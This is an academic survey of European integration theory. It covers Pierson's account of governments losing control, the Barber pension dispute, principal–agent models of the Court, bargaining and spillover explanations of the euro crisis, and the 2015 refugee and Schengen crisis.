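Pierson (1994) argues in *The Path to European Integration* that governments can dominate every negotiation and still gradually lose control. He compares the EU with the United States Senate, whose designers had state legislatures choose senators so that the senators would defend the states' interests. Over time, senators freed themselves from this supervision, well before a constitutional amendment introduced popular election in 1913.

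In the article that he developed from this paper in 1996, Pierson traced gaps in governments' control to four sources:

- **Autonomous institutions.** The Court and the Commission have aims and expertise of their own. Ministers can postpone a difficult decision, but judges have to decide the cases that reach them. They vote in secret and publish no dissenting opinions, so a government cannot tell how its own nominee voted.
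- **Short time horizons.** Politicians who face an election soon may accept a rule whose costs will fall on their successors.
- **Unforeseen effects.** European decisions cover so many connected subjects that nobody can follow all their consequences, and ministers leave much of the detail to experts.
- **Changed preferences.** New governments inherit laws that their predecessors accepted, whether or not they would have accepted them.

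Social security for migrant workers illustrates unforeseen effects. The Treaty of Rome provided for it mainly to help workers move between countries, and governments already had similar agreements. By the early 1990s the Court had made more than three hundred decisions on coordinating social policy. As a result, a state generally could not reserve social benefits for its own citizens or require recipients to use them only on its territory. Pierson reports that governments did not grasp the full importance of this until the end of the 1980s.

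He then describes three obstacles to closing such gaps. First, the common institutions resist losing power, and the Commission can decline to propose the necessary law. Second, governments need a large majority to change a law and unanimity to change the treaty. Third, people have made plans that depend on the existing rules, so reversing those rules becomes more disruptive every year. A government that wanted to weaken the Court, for instance, would have to consider whether the single market could work without it.

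This last obstacle is the hardest to observe. Pierson notes that people usually stop fighting for an alternative once it has become too hard to adopt. But they would also not fight for it if they were content with the present arrangement. Researchers therefore need evidence from before people adapted, showing that governments wanted something else.

### From equal pay to the Barber protocol

Sex equality law provides some of this evidence. Article 119 of the Treaty of Rome required equal pay for men and women, but the governments expected it to have little practical effect. It was a face-saving concession to France, which had failed to get its partners to harmonise their social policies. The governments did little about it for almost two decades.

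In 1976 the Court ruled for Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian air stewardess whose airline had paid her less than her male colleagues. The ruling gave Article 119 direct effect, but only from then on, except for claims already under way. Governments were meanwhile passing equality directives as an easy way to respond to the women's movement. Officials who had negotiated the directives later told the political scientist Catherine Hoskyns that they had not known how much force these laws would have. The more conservative governments of the 1980s were reluctant to add new directives but could not easily remove the old ones.

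An Irish parliamentary committee concluded in 1984 that working women had probably gained more from Community membership than anyone except farmers. It credited the Community with ending the rule that made women leave their jobs when they married, and with introducing maternity leave. *Women's Rights, the European Court and Supranational Constitutionalism* argues that lawsuits over issues like these create rights that strengthen activists and common institutions, and so reduce governments' control over how the law later develops.

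The argument over money began with occupational pensions, which employers provide on top of the state pension. In 1986 the Court held that these pensions counted as pay under Article 119. Two months later the Council passed a directive that gave pension schemes until 1993 to comply and delayed the equalisation of pension ages. In 1990 the Court ruled for Douglas Barber, a British man who had lost his job at 52. His employer's scheme would have paid a woman in his position a pension immediately, but a man had to be 55. Because the Court based its decision on the treaty, the directive could not protect the schemes.

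The judges limited claims for the past, but so vaguely that nobody knew what the ruling would cost. Suppose a man retires in 2000 after 40 years in a scheme that pays women from 60 and men from 65. He has earned a pension of 10,000 a year, 250 for each year of service. If equal treatment covers the whole pension, the scheme owes him 50,000 for the five years between 60 and 65. If it covers only the ten years he worked after the 1990 ruling, the scheme owes him 12,500.

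By the highest estimates, the widest interpretation of the ruling would have cost £40 billion in Britain and 35 billion marks in Germany. After intense lobbying, the governments added a protocol to the Maastricht treaty that limited equal treatment to pensions earned after the date of the ruling, 17 May 1990. The Court adopted the same limit in 1993, shortly before the treaty took effect. In 1994 it held that the limit did not apply to the right to join a scheme, which women could claim back to 1976. But the women had to pay the missing contributions, and states could restrict late claims, so this ruling cost the schemes much less.

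Garrett and colleagues stress that the Court gave way once all the governments had shown their resolve, while Pierson stresses how hard it was to make it do so. Both descriptions are accurate, and the outcome was a compromise that neither the Court nor the governments had planned. Governments avoided most of the cost of equal pensions for past service but accepted equal pensions for the future, which many of them had tried to delay only a few years earlier. Pierson's account better explains how governments came to face this choice, while the model of Garrett and colleagues better explains why the judges retreated on past service but not on the principle of equal pensions.

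### How much freedom an agent has

Pollack (2008), in *The New Institutionalisms and European Integration*, observes that historical institutionalists have been slow to get beyond broad metaphors such as "lock-in". In earlier work, beginning in 1997, he used principal–agent theory to specify how much freedom a common institution has. The governments are the principals, who delegate a task, and the Court or Commission is the agent that carries it out. The agent has more freedom when the principals disagree, when the rules make it hard to overrule, when it knows things they do not, and when firms or national judges will defend it.

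The rule for overruling an agent can matter more than the number of governments that dislike its decision. Suppose the Court must decide how many years of back pay a worker can claim. Five governments prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 years, and the judges prefer 10. If the judges allow 8 years and only a unanimous vote can change the ruling, the government that wants 8 will block any change, even though the other four want fewer years.

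Insisting on 10 years would be riskier, because all five governments would gain by moving to 8, and even the Court's ally would prefer anything above 6 to leaving the ruling alone. The judges could end up with fewer years than if they had chosen 8. If four votes were enough to change the ruling, the judges could safely allow no more than 3 years, because four governments would vote to reduce anything higher.

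The Commission is a second potential ally for the Court because it controls proposals for new laws. Governments also have fewer ways to supervise judges than to supervise the Commission, whose detailed decisions they monitor through committees of national officials. They can refuse to reappoint a judge after six years, but judges vote in secret, so governments have difficulty knowing whom to punish. By Pollack's criteria, the Court should therefore be freer than the Commission, and freest when it interprets the treaty itself.

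### The statistical dispute

In 1997 Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz set out a revised form of neofunctionalism called supranational governance theory. They argued that people who trade, invest or travel across borders run into conflicting national rules and ask for common ones. Common institutions supply the rules and settle disputes about them, which makes further exchange easier and increases the demand for rules.

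Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell tested part of this theory in 1998, using data on preliminary references. They found that courts in countries that traded more with other members sent more references to Luxembourg, which is consistent with trade giving rise to legal disputes. But large economies are likely to have both more trade and more references anyway. The number of references also measures demand for rulings, not whether the judges ruled against governments' wishes.

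Governments can submit written arguments in cases that do not involve them directly, and these submissions indicate which side each government supports. In a 2008 study of rulings from 1987 to 1997, Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla found that the Court was more likely to decide in a government's favour when other governments backed it. They concluded that the judges were responding to the threats that governments might pass a law to override the Court or might tolerate another government's refusal to comply.

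Stone Sweet and Brunell reanalysed the same data in 2012 and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, and that noncompliance usually led to more litigation instead of silencing the Court. They added that in the few cases where governments had tried to undo a ruling, the judges had continued in the same direction. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla defended their original findings in a reply.

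Part of the difficulty is that a government's submission is a legal argument as well as a political signal. Suppose governments support a partner in 50 cases where the partner's legal position is strong, and the partner wins 40. They stay silent in 50 cases where its position is weak, and it wins 15. Support would then appear to raise the chance of winning from 30 to 80 per cent, even if the judges had looked only at the law.

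In 2016, Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin compared cases in which governments could reverse the Court by qualified majority with cases in which they needed unanimity. They found that rulings followed governments' positions more closely where reversal was easier. Good legal arguments should be equally persuasive under either voting rule, so this difference is better evidence that judges take the threat of override into account than agreement between rulings and governments' positions alone. It also supports Pollack's view that the Court's freedom varies with the rules for reversing it.

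### Whether governments foresaw the results

Moravcsik replies to Pierson that unwelcome consequences do not show that governments have lost control. Governments know that any serious agreement will sometimes produce results they dislike, so they create institutions to hold one another to its terms. In his view, an institution that never severely inconvenienced anyone would not matter much. He adds that Pierson wrongly expected European social policy to grow beyond governments' control.

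This answer works well for individual cases, since a government that joins a court system can expect to lose sometimes, but less well for direct effect and supremacy, which changed who could bring a case and what national judges had to do. Moravcsik himself wrote in 1993, in a passage that Pierson quotes, that the Court's decisions "clearly transcend what was initially foreseen and desired by most national governments".

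He could still argue that governments came to accept what they had not foreseen. Before the Amsterdam treaty, the British government proposed letting a qualified majority of ministers overturn the Court's decisions. It also proposed that only each country's highest court should be able to refer cases, which would have ended references from lower courts, the source of many cases. Garrett and colleagues report that France, Germany and several of their neighbours valued an effective legal system more than Britain did. The treaty included neither proposal. But any one of those governments could have blocked the changes, so the proposals' failure is weak evidence that most governments would have chosen such a powerful court in 1957.

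## The euro and its crisis

To complete the single market, governments also had to let people move money freely across borders. In June 1988 they agreed to abolish most of their remaining capital controls by July 1990, though four poorer members had more time. This gave supporters of a common currency a new argument. Eleven countries adopted the euro in January 1999, and 21 of the Union's 27 members use it in 2026. Between 2010 and 2015 the monetary union came close to losing members, and governments responded with rescue funds, stricter budget rules and a common bank supervisor.

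### Why a single market seemed to need a single currency

A country cannot combine free movement of capital, a fixed exchange rate and an independent monetary policy for long. Suppose France and Germany fix the rate between the franc and the mark while interest rates are 5 per cent in France and 8 per cent in Germany. Investors who trust the fixed rate can earn 3 percentage points more by selling francs and buying marks. The French central bank then has to buy those francs with its foreign reserves. Before the reserves run out, it must raise its interest rate to the German level, let the franc fall, or stop people from moving money abroad.

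Under the European Monetary System of 1979, France and Italy had used capital controls to keep some freedom over interest rates. Without these controls, they could hold their exchange rates steady only by following the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The Italian economist Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa concluded that the single market needed a single currency, and in 1989 a committee of central bankers under Delors produced a plan for one.

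Pressure from currency traders soon gave the argument some support. It forced Britain and Italy to abandon their exchange-rate limits in September 1992, and in August 1993 the remaining members widened the limits for most of their currencies to 15 per cent either way.

But the argument shows only that governments had to give up one of three things. They could have let their currencies float, as Sweden and Poland do inside the single market today. The functional link is therefore weak by Niemann's test, unless governments also had strong reasons to want stable exchange rates. Some did, because every devaluation disrupted the common farm prices and angered competitors in neighbouring countries.

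### Maastricht as a Franco-German bargain

Intergovernmentalists start from what France and Germany each wanted. The Bundesbank set interest rates to suit Germany, and France had to follow. France would have a vote in a common central bank. Germany already controlled its own monetary policy and needed an agreement less, so bargaining theory predicts that it would dictate most of the terms.

The Maastricht treaty created the European Central Bank (ECB). Its main task is to keep prices stable, and no government may instruct it. To join the euro, countries had to meet targets that included a budget deficit of no more than 3 per cent of GDP.

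The dates count against a popular version of this account, in which Germany gave up the mark in return for French consent to German unification. Governments asked Delors's committee for a plan in June 1988 and approved its first stage in June 1989, months before the Berlin Wall opened. Unification may still have affected the pace, because Chancellor Helmut Kohl needed his neighbours' goodwill when he agreed in December 1989 to start treaty negotiations within a year.

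Moravcsik argues that governments designed the euro to serve the economic aims of firms and those of ruling coalitions, such as low inflation or low interest rates. His argument explains the euro's terms better than it explains why Germany, which already had low inflation, wanted a common currency. German exporters did, however, stand to gain from a currency that would not rise whenever a neighbour devalued.

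### What the treaty left out

The Maastricht Treaty centralised monetary policy but not the policies that usually go with it. The EU had no common budget large enough to help a country in recession. Governments instead promised to limit their deficits, and under the treaty no member would be liable for another's debts. France and Germany broke the deficit limit, and in November 2003 EU finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against them.

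Each country also kept supervising its own banks, although they increasingly lent across borders. If a large bank failed, its home government had to rescue it alone.

The third gap was the lack of a lender for governments. Suppose a government owes €120 billion. At 3 per cent interest it pays €3.6 billion a year, which it can afford. If investors begin to fear a default and demand 7 per cent, the bill rises towards €8.4 billion as the government replaces its old bonds. If it cannot pay that much, it defaults because investors feared it would. A country with its own currency can have its central bank buy the bonds, but the treaty bars the ECB from lending to governments directly.

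Meanwhile the members' economies diverged. *The Political Economy of the Euro Crisis* (Copelovitch, Frieden and Walter 2016) compares Germany and Spain between 1998 and 2007. Inflation averaged 1.5 per cent a year in Germany and 3.2 per cent in Spain, so over nine years Spanish prices rose about 16 per cent relative to German prices. Labour costs per unit of output fell by 3.9 per cent in Germany and rose by 30.4 per cent in Spain. The ECB's main interest rate was around 3 per cent for most of this time. After inflation, borrowing at that rate cost about 1.5 per cent a year in Germany and slightly below zero in Spain.

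Private borrowing from abroad financed Spain's boom. Its public debt was only about 36 per cent of GDP in 2007, compared with about 64 per cent in Germany, so stricter enforcement of the deficit rules would not have prevented its crisis.

### The crisis from 2010 to 2015

In late 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the country's deficit was far higher than the previous government had reported. Investors demanded much higher interest to lend to Greece, then began to scrutinize other countries that depended on foreign loans. Copelovitch and colleagues describe the result as a classic balance-of-payments crisis, in which foreign lending suddenly stops, except that the countries could not devalue. Most of the dates and amounts below come from their chronology.

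| Date | Measure | Amount or main provision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | First loans to Greece | €110 billion |
| May 2010 | European Financial Stability Facility, a temporary rescue fund | Could lend €440 billion |
| November 2010 | Loans to Ireland | €85 billion |
| May 2011 | Loans to Portugal | €78 billion |
| December 2011 | "Six-pack" of laws on budgets and economic imbalances | Made it harder for ministers to block fines |
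| March 2012 | Second Greek package | €130 billion, with losses for private lenders |
| March 2012 | Fiscal compact, which 25 governments signed | Generally limits deficits to 0.5 per cent of GDP, after allowing for the business cycle |
| June 2012 | Loans for Spanish banks | Up to €100 billion |
| September 2012 | ECB bond-buying programme | No limit set in advance |
| September 2012 | European Stability Mechanism, a permanent rescue fund | Could lend €500 billion |
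| March 2013 | Loans to Cyprus | €10 billion, with losses for large depositors |
| November 2014 | ECB takes over bank supervision | About 120 of the largest banking groups |
| August 2015 | Third Greek package | Up to €86 billion |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) contributed to several of these loans, and the borrowers had to cut spending and reform their economies in return. In Ireland, rescuing banks pushed the government's deficit above 30 per cent of GDP in 2010. In Greece, banks lost money because they held their own government's bonds. Weak banks and weak governments were weakening each other's finances, so in June 2012 euro-area leaders endorsed a banking union with a common supervisor and a common procedure for closing failed banks.

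Investors remained nervous, and Spain's ten-year borrowing cost rose above 7 per cent in July 2012. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". In September the ECB promised to buy the bonds of a country in difficulty, without a fixed limit, if that country accepted a programme from the rescue fund. The ECB bought no bonds under this scheme, but Spain's borrowing cost still fell to little more than 5 per cent by the end of the year, because investors who expect a buyer have less reason to fear default.

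The last confrontation came in 2015, after Greek voters elected the left-wing Syriza party on a promise to end austerity and keep the euro. In July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum. The Greek government then accepted harsher terms at a summit that lasted more than 17 hours.

### A game of chicken over who pays

In 2015, Frank Schimmelfennig applied liberal intergovernmentalism to the euro crisis. He argued that every government wanted to save the euro because a break-up would have been costly for all, but they disagreed about who should pay. Northern governments with sound finances wanted the debtor countries to bear the cost, while the debtors wanted to share it. He compared the dispute to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

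In *Wait, see and hope*, Benczes (2017) ranks the possible outcomes for each side. Each side most prefers to hold out while the other concedes. Its second choice is for both to concede, and its third is to concede alone. The worst outcome is for both to hold out. The invented figures below follow this order, with the north's gain first and the south's second.

| | South concedes | South holds out |
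|---|---|---|
| **North concedes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North holds out** | 4, 1 | −8, −48 |

A government's best choice here depends on what the other side will do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds out and *L* a government's loss from a break-up. Holding out is worth 4(1 − *p*) − *Lp* on average, and conceding is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Holding out is better when *p* is less than 1/(2 + *L*), which is 10 per cent for the north and 2 per cent for the south. The north can accept five times as much risk of a break-up, so the south is more likely to give way.

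The terms of the rescues fit this prediction. Germany and its allies lent on strict conditions, refused to issue joint bonds with the debtors, and left them to make most of the adjustment. But the theory depends on what each country stood to lose from a break-up, which is hard to measure. Nobody knew how much a break-up would have cost Germany, and some economists thought Greece might gain from devaluing.

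Benczes accepts the theory but thinks Schimmelfennig chose the wrong game. He prefers a war of attrition, in which each government delays, hoping another will give in first, without knowing how much pain the others can stand. The longer they wait, the more everyone loses. This better explains why governments argued for months before lending to Greece in 2010. Both games, however, imply that the side with more to lose usually pays.

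The dispute over what governments wanted is more serious. Hodson (2019), in *The New Intergovernmentalism and the Euro Crisis*, concludes that economic interests alone do not explain why leaders kept Greece in the euro. Hodson notes that French and German lending to the crisis countries fell from $1.9 trillion in 2008 to $800 billion in 2012. By 2015 the Institute of International Finance, a banking lobby that had campaigned for help to Greece, was calm about a Greek exit. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, proposed that Greece leave the euro temporarily.

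The same figures partly support Schimmelfennig. Bargaining theory predicts that Greece would get worse terms in 2015 if its exit had become less dangerous for the creditors, and Greece did get worse terms. The theory explains less well why the creditors lent again when many of them thought they could bear an exit.

The ECB's role in the crisis is also hard to explain in intergovernmentalist terms. Its promise to buy bonds calmed investors more than any summit had, although the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, opposed it. He had one vote on the ECB's governing council, so Germany's strength in negotiations between governments did not help him. An intergovernmentalist can reply that governments kept some control, since the ECB would buy bonds only after governments had agreed on a rescue programme.

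### Functional pressure and the cost of leaving

Niemann and Ioannou (2015), in *European economic integration in times of crisis*, explain the same reforms through spillover. They identify three mismatches in the Maastricht design. The first was between a common monetary policy and national budgets, and the second was between cross-border banks and national supervisors. The third arose when these two problems combined, as weak banks and indebted governments began to endanger each other. Hardly anyone noticed the mismatches in good years. The crisis resulted from them and also made them worse.

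The euro comes closer to passing Niemann's test for a strong functional link than coal or atomic energy did. Governments cared a great deal about the original goal, and Chancellor Angela Merkel told the German parliament that "Europe fails if the euro fails". Governments also saw no acceptable alternative, because they and firms had spent heavily on adopting the euro, and a departing country would have risked a run on its banks and defaults on debts it owed in euros. Even the British finance minister, George Osborne, called a banking union necessary for a stable euro, although Britain had no intention of joining one.

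Niemann and Ioannou use such speeches as evidence that politicians found the functional argument convincing. But a government that wants something for other reasons can also call it necessary, which weakens this evidence. The speeches do show that leaders thought the argument would persuade others, and few leaders had used it before the crisis.

Niemann and Ioannou's evidence on political spillover is mixed. In 2011 the heads of 51 large French and German companies ran a newspaper campaign for more aid to the debtor countries. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, asked for stricter sanctions on deficits before the Commission proposed them, and similar rules appeared in the six-pack. But Niemann and Ioannou found no evidence that the Commission included the rules because of the lobbying.

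They also cite a 2013 survey by the accountancy network Grant Thornton in which 89 per cent of business leaders in the euro area favoured further economic integration. Hodson, citing a Grant Thornton report from the same year, puts the figure at 66 per cent and support for deeper political integration at only 40 per cent. Whichever economic figure is right, business leaders wanted the euro to survive more than they wanted a political union.

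Investors put more pressure on governments than the lobbyists did. In May 2010 the president of Cyprus asked for a few days to consider the new rescue fund. Merkel refused because she wanted a decision before markets reopened after the weekend. Niemann and Ioannou treat the markets as an actor pushing for integration, but this stretches Haas's theory, in which groups turn to common institutions for new policies. Bondholders who sold Greek debt were only protecting their money.

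The actions of officials in the common institutions are better evidence for neofunctionalism. The European Parliament could amend only four of the six laws in the six-pack, but it made ministers negotiate over all six together. The ECB argued for common bank supervision and then became the supervisor. Some observers cited by Niemann and Ioannou think it also held back from larger bond purchases early in the crisis to make governments act. If they are right, this was cultivated spillover by a body with its own money, which officials such as Hallstein never had. Ioannou worked for the ECB, so he had some stake in the question, though he and Niemann also report criticism of the bank.

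Niemann and Ioannou concede that mainstream neofunctionalism cannot explain why governments stopped short of a fiscal union, since the functional case for one was at least as strong as the case for common bank supervision. Governments also kept control of the rescue funds, outside the Union's ordinary institutions. In Schmitter's terms, the permanent fund was spill-around, while the banking union came closer to spillover.

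### Failing forward

*Failing Forward* (2016) combines the two accounts. Its argument is that intergovernmentalists can explain each agreement and neofunctionalists can explain why another one follows. The cycle runs as follows:

1. Governments with different preferences settle on the least that all of them can accept.
2. The resulting institution lacks something it needs to do its job.
3. The gap contributes to a crisis, and officials of the common institutions press for more authority.
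4. Governments bargain again and add just enough to contain the crisis.
5. The repaired institution is stronger but still incomplete, so the cycle can start again.

Maastricht was the first round of this cycle, and the temporary rescue fund of 2010 was the second. In December 2011 the ECB offered banks cheap three-year loans. Spanish and Italian banks used some of the money to buy their own governments' bonds, which calmed investors for a few months but tied the banks more closely to their governments. The crisis of summer 2012 led to the banking union. Leaders had hoped that a common supervisor would allow the permanent rescue fund to put capital directly into weak banks, but the fund never did so, even when Cypriot banks were failing in 2013.

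Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021), in *Failing forward*, say that this is one pattern of integration among several, and that it can also end in disintegration. They expect it mainly under three conditions:

- **A severe crisis.** It affects many members, does not resemble problems that leaders know how to handle, and threatens the survival of the common arrangement.
- **Some existing common authority, but not full authority.** Officials with no powers have little influence over the response, and officials with full powers have little more to gain.
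- **A high cost of going back.** Greece and Cyprus accepted years of austerity to keep the euro, and even sceptical creditors thought expelling them too risky.

The third condition depends partly on whether governments can suspend an arrangement for a while. Greece and Cyprus both restricted withdrawals and transfers abroad during their banking crises and later lifted the restrictions. They could not have left the euro for a few months in the same way. During the refugee crisis of 2015, by contrast, governments could reintroduce border checks with much less disruption than leaving the euro would have caused.

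Jones and colleagues are most persuasive about stopgaps that leaders knew were inadequate. Short political horizons can explain these, as Pierson argued about other European decisions, but a lack of foresight cannot. A chancellor who expects to lose votes over a rescue has reason to agree to as little as possible and leave the rest for later.

Their account of bargaining is less convincing because it relies on the lowest-common-denominator model, which Moravcsik himself gave up in 1998. Germany agreed to rescue funds it had at first resisted because the other governments' troubles threatened its own banks and exports. A model that includes the harm from failing to agree, such as the game of chicken, explains this better.

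The cycle is also hard to refute. Jones and colleagues accept that there may be no objective definition of a complete institution, so they rely on whether decision-makers come to see a gap, but almost any agreement short of a federal state leaves someone dissatisfied. Researchers can test the three conditions that Jones and colleagues set out, provided that they judge how damaging a retreat would be before they know whether governments retreated.

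### New intergovernmentalism

Christopher Bickerton, Dermot Hodson and Uwe Puetter think integration changed in kind after Maastricht. Governments cooperated in more areas but avoided giving new powers to the Commission and the Court. In 2015 they offered six hypotheses:

- Governments now work mainly by deliberation and consensus, at every level.
- The Commission and other common institutions do not always seek closer union.
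- When governments delegate, they prefer new specialised bodies to the Commission.
- Voters' distrust of political elites directly affects what governments want from the Union.
- The line between high and low politics has blurred.
- The Union is in lasting political disequilibrium, because its way of integrating adds to public discontent.

Hodson argues that the euro crisis fits these claims. The share of people who tended to trust the EU fell from 58 per cent in April 2007 to 31 per cent in November 2013. Mainstream parties' share of the vote fell from 86 per cent in 2004 to 72 per cent in 2015. Governments therefore avoided treaty changes that might require referendums. They created the permanent rescue fund and the fiscal compact through separate treaties, and amended the main treaty only by a simplified procedure that made referendums less likely.

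The fiscal compact is a doubtful example of a general reluctance among governments to strengthen common institutions. Merkel wanted to put the new rules into the Union's own treaties, and governments turned to a separate treaty only after the British prime minister, David Cameron, refused to agree in December 2011. His veto explains that choice at least as well as a general reluctance does.

Schimmelfennig questioned how much of the theory was new and pointed to bank supervision as evidence against it, because governments averse to supranational decisions had given the ECB authority over their largest banks. Other critics noted that the Commission gained power too. Under the six-pack, a fine the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it, whereas previously a qualified majority had to vote in favour.

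Hodson replies that the banking union was not a simple case of delegation. Governments did put part of the arrangements for its resolution fund, which pays for closing failed banks, into another separate treaty. New intergovernmentalists also count the ECB among the new specialised bodies. This saves the hypothesis but weakens the reasoning behind it. Hodson says that governments favour such bodies because they keep a high degree of control over them, but governments have less control over the ECB than over almost any other common institution.

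His case about the Commission is stronger. Niemann and Ioannou agree that it did little to promote integration in the first years of the crisis. In 2016 it recommended setting the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero, although both had broken the deficit rules. A body that always wanted to expand its authority would have been keener to use its new power.

The claim about deliberation is the hardest to accept. Vivien Schmidt, a scholar of European politics, objected that new intergovernmentalists neglected power, since Germany entered these discussions with far more influence than others. Hodson acknowledges the hard bargaining but stresses that leaders kept looking for solutions everyone could accept. Governments playing chicken would also keep talking, so the length and frequency of summits don't show which account is right. Evidence that a creditor government changed its view after hearing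 an argument, while its costs stayed the same, would support Hodson.

### Where the four accounts conflict

| | Liberal intergovernmentalism | Neofunctionalism | Failing forward | New intergovernmentalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Why governments kept the euro** | A break-up would have cost every member more | Earlier integration had made exit too costly | The same, in the midst of a severe crisis | Political commitment as well as cost |
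| **How they agreed** | Hard bargaining | Officials, business and investors pushed them further | Hard bargaining with minimal results | Deliberation and consensus |
| **What common officials did** | Little that changed the outcome | Sought and won more authority | Used crises to seek more authority | Did not always seek more authority |
| **Why gaps remained** | Creditors would not pay to close them | No clear explanation | Preferences differed too much | Leaders feared further loss of public trust |

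Liberal intergovernmentalists and neofunctionalists agree that leaving the euro would have been very expensive, but disagree mainly about what this implies. The cost existed because governments had created the euro. If that earlier agreement largely determined what they wanted in 2010, this is the feedback that Haas described. Schimmelfennig drew this conclusion in *Zwischen Neo- und Postfunktionalismus* (2012), arguing that intergovernmentalism best explains the euro's original design but that neofunctionalism explained more once the crisis began. In *Liberal Intergovernmentalism and the Crises of the European Union* (2018), he found that liberal intergovernmentalism only partly explained what governments wanted.

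The two theories can therefore both be right about different stages. Spillover explains why the members preferred a common solution, and relative need explains who paid for it. *States Choose but Not Under Circumstances of Their Own Making* (2016) similarly concludes that the crisis did not decisively support either theory.

Other disagreements are about the same stage, and not all of them can be resolved this way. One is whether governments at the summits were bargaining or mostly deliberating, although a single meeting can include both. Another is whether common officials changed the outcome or governments would have reached it without them. *What is intergovernmental about the EU's '(new) intergovernmentalist' turn* finds that the European Council played a central part in the euro reforms and worked effectively with the Commission, which supplied important technical expertise. By Moravcsik's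 test, this shows that the Commission was involved but not that it had influence. The ECB's influence is easier to establish, because no government could have made the promise it made to buy bonds.

### What remains incomplete in 2026

The banking union still has no common deposit insurance. The Commission proposed a scheme in November 2015 in which banks across the participating countries would eventually have insured one another's depositors. Germany and some other creditor countries wanted weaker banks to reduce their risks first, while Italy resisted limits on banks' holdings of their own government's bonds. National schemes remain responsible for repaying depositors, so a large bank failure could again weaken the government behind the scheme.

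The rescue fund's revised treaty, which governments signed in early 2021, has not taken effect either. It would let the fund lend up to €68 billion to the common resolution fund, which holds about €80 billion paid in by banks. Every member has to ratify the treaty, and Italy's lower house rejected it in December 2023 by 184 votes to 72. Opponents feared that the revision would make a restructuring of Italian debt more likely.

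The euro area has no permanent common budget that could support a member in recession, although governments borrowed together temporarily during the pandemic. The ECB added another conditional bond-buying programme in 2022. It has therefore partly taken on the role of lender to governments, though the treaty still bans it from lending to them directly.

Jones and colleagues would expect this slow progress, because no crisis since 2015 has threatened the euro's survival as seriously. Liberal intergovernmentalists would expect it too, since creditors have little reason to share risks while debtors can borrow cheaply. It is harder for neofunctionalists to explain, because the functional case for deposit insurance has been familiar for over a decade but has not persuaded governments.

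## The refugee crisis and Brexit

In the summer of 2015, hundreds of thousands of people crossed the Aegean Sea to seek asylum in the Union, and governments responded mostly by closing borders. A year later, British voters chose to leave the Union. In both cases the countries depended heavily on one another but did not integrate further. These events drew attention to postfunctionalism, the theory that mass politics and national identity now limit what elites can integrate.

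### Common borders and national asylum systems

Countries in the Schengen area do not routinely check people who cross from one to another. They share an external border, but each country guards its own stretch of it and decides its own asylum claims. The Dublin rules determine which country handles a claim, usually the one where the applicant first entered the area. If the applicant moves on, other countries can send them back to that country.

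These rules placed most of the responsibility on Greece and Italy. *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis* (Schimmelfennig, 2017) reports that the number of asylum-seekers in the Union doubled in 2015 to almost 1.3 million. The Mediterranean countries stopped registering many of them and let them travel north, often to Germany or Sweden, where conditions for refugees were better.

Neofunctionalists had cited the common visa and asylum rules as an example of functional spillover from open borders. By the same reasoning, the failure of those rules should have led to a common border force and a common asylum system. The Commission proposed letting Frontex, the Union's border agency, send guards to a country without its government's consent, but governments and the European Parliament refused. Frontex and the asylum agency got more staff and money, but no power to overrule a government.

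### The relocation vote

In September 2015 the Council agreed to relocate 160,000 asylum-seekers, mostly from Greece and Italy, to other members. It approved 120,000 of these places by qualified majority, outvoting the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Poland voted in favour, but a new Polish government took office two months later and refused to accept anyone.

By April 2017 governments had carried out less than 10 per cent of the planned relocations. They eventually relocated about 35,000 people, or 22 per cent of the planned number, partly because fewer people qualified than governments had expected. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the relocation decision at the Court of Justice and lost in 2017. In 2020 the Court ruled that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had broken European law by refusing to take part, but the scheme had already expired. Pooling sovereignty allowed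 a majority to impose a duty on these governments, but relocation still depended on their own officials.

Germany reintroduced border checks in September 2015, and Austria, Denmark, France, Norway and Sweden did the same. The Schengen rules allowed temporary checks, so these countries could suspend part of Schengen without leaving it. Governments repeatedly renewed the checks, and in 2024 Germany extended them to all its land borders. This was a mild form of spillback, since governments stopped honouring a commitment without repealing it.

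Countries from Austria to Macedonia closed the Balkan route in early 2016. In March the Union made a deal with Turkey, which agreed to take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands. In return, the Union promised up to €6 billion for refugees in Turkey and agreed to resettle one Syrian from Turkey for each Syrian sent back.

### Why the euro crisis ended differently

Schimmelfennig compares the refugee crisis with the euro crisis, which had led to rescue funds and a common bank supervisor. Both crises began with a shock from outside that exposed gaps in an earlier agreement. In both, governments argued about how to share the burden, and Eurosceptic parties gained support. He concludes that neither conflict among governments nor public opposition can explain why only the euro crisis led to more integration.

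| | Euro crisis | Refugee crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside shock** | American financial crisis | War and repression in the Middle East |
| **Gap in the earlier agreement** | No rescue fund or common bank supervision | No system for sharing responsibility for asylum-seekers |
| **Estimated cost of a break-up** | 20–25 per cent of GDP for Germany and 40–50 per cent for weaker members, in the first year | At most 0.2 per cent of GDP a year |
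| **What a government could do alone** | Very little | Close its border or help migrants reach the next country |
| **Common bodies** | A central bank with its own money and powers | Two agencies that could only assist governments |

The bank UBS made the euro estimates in the middle of the crisis and may have set them too high. Even if they were ten times too high, leaving the euro would still have cost Germany about ten times as much as the end of Schengen.

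These costs changed the bargaining. In the game of chicken over the euro, conceding alone was worth 1, which was better than the heavy loss if both sides held out. Suppose a country far from the migration routes would get 2 instead of that loss, because border checks would hardly hurt it. It then does better by refusing to accept refugees whatever the others do. If they concede, it gets 4 instead of 3, and if they hold out, it gets 2 instead of 1. Threatening to let Schengen collapse would therefore not persuade it to accept refugees.

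An intergovernmentalist could accept all of this. Neofunctionalism helped explain why governments that had come to depend on the euro wanted so badly to keep it, but Schengen had created no comparable dependence. Intergovernmentalism is enough to explain the refugee case, because the reluctant governments had little to lose.

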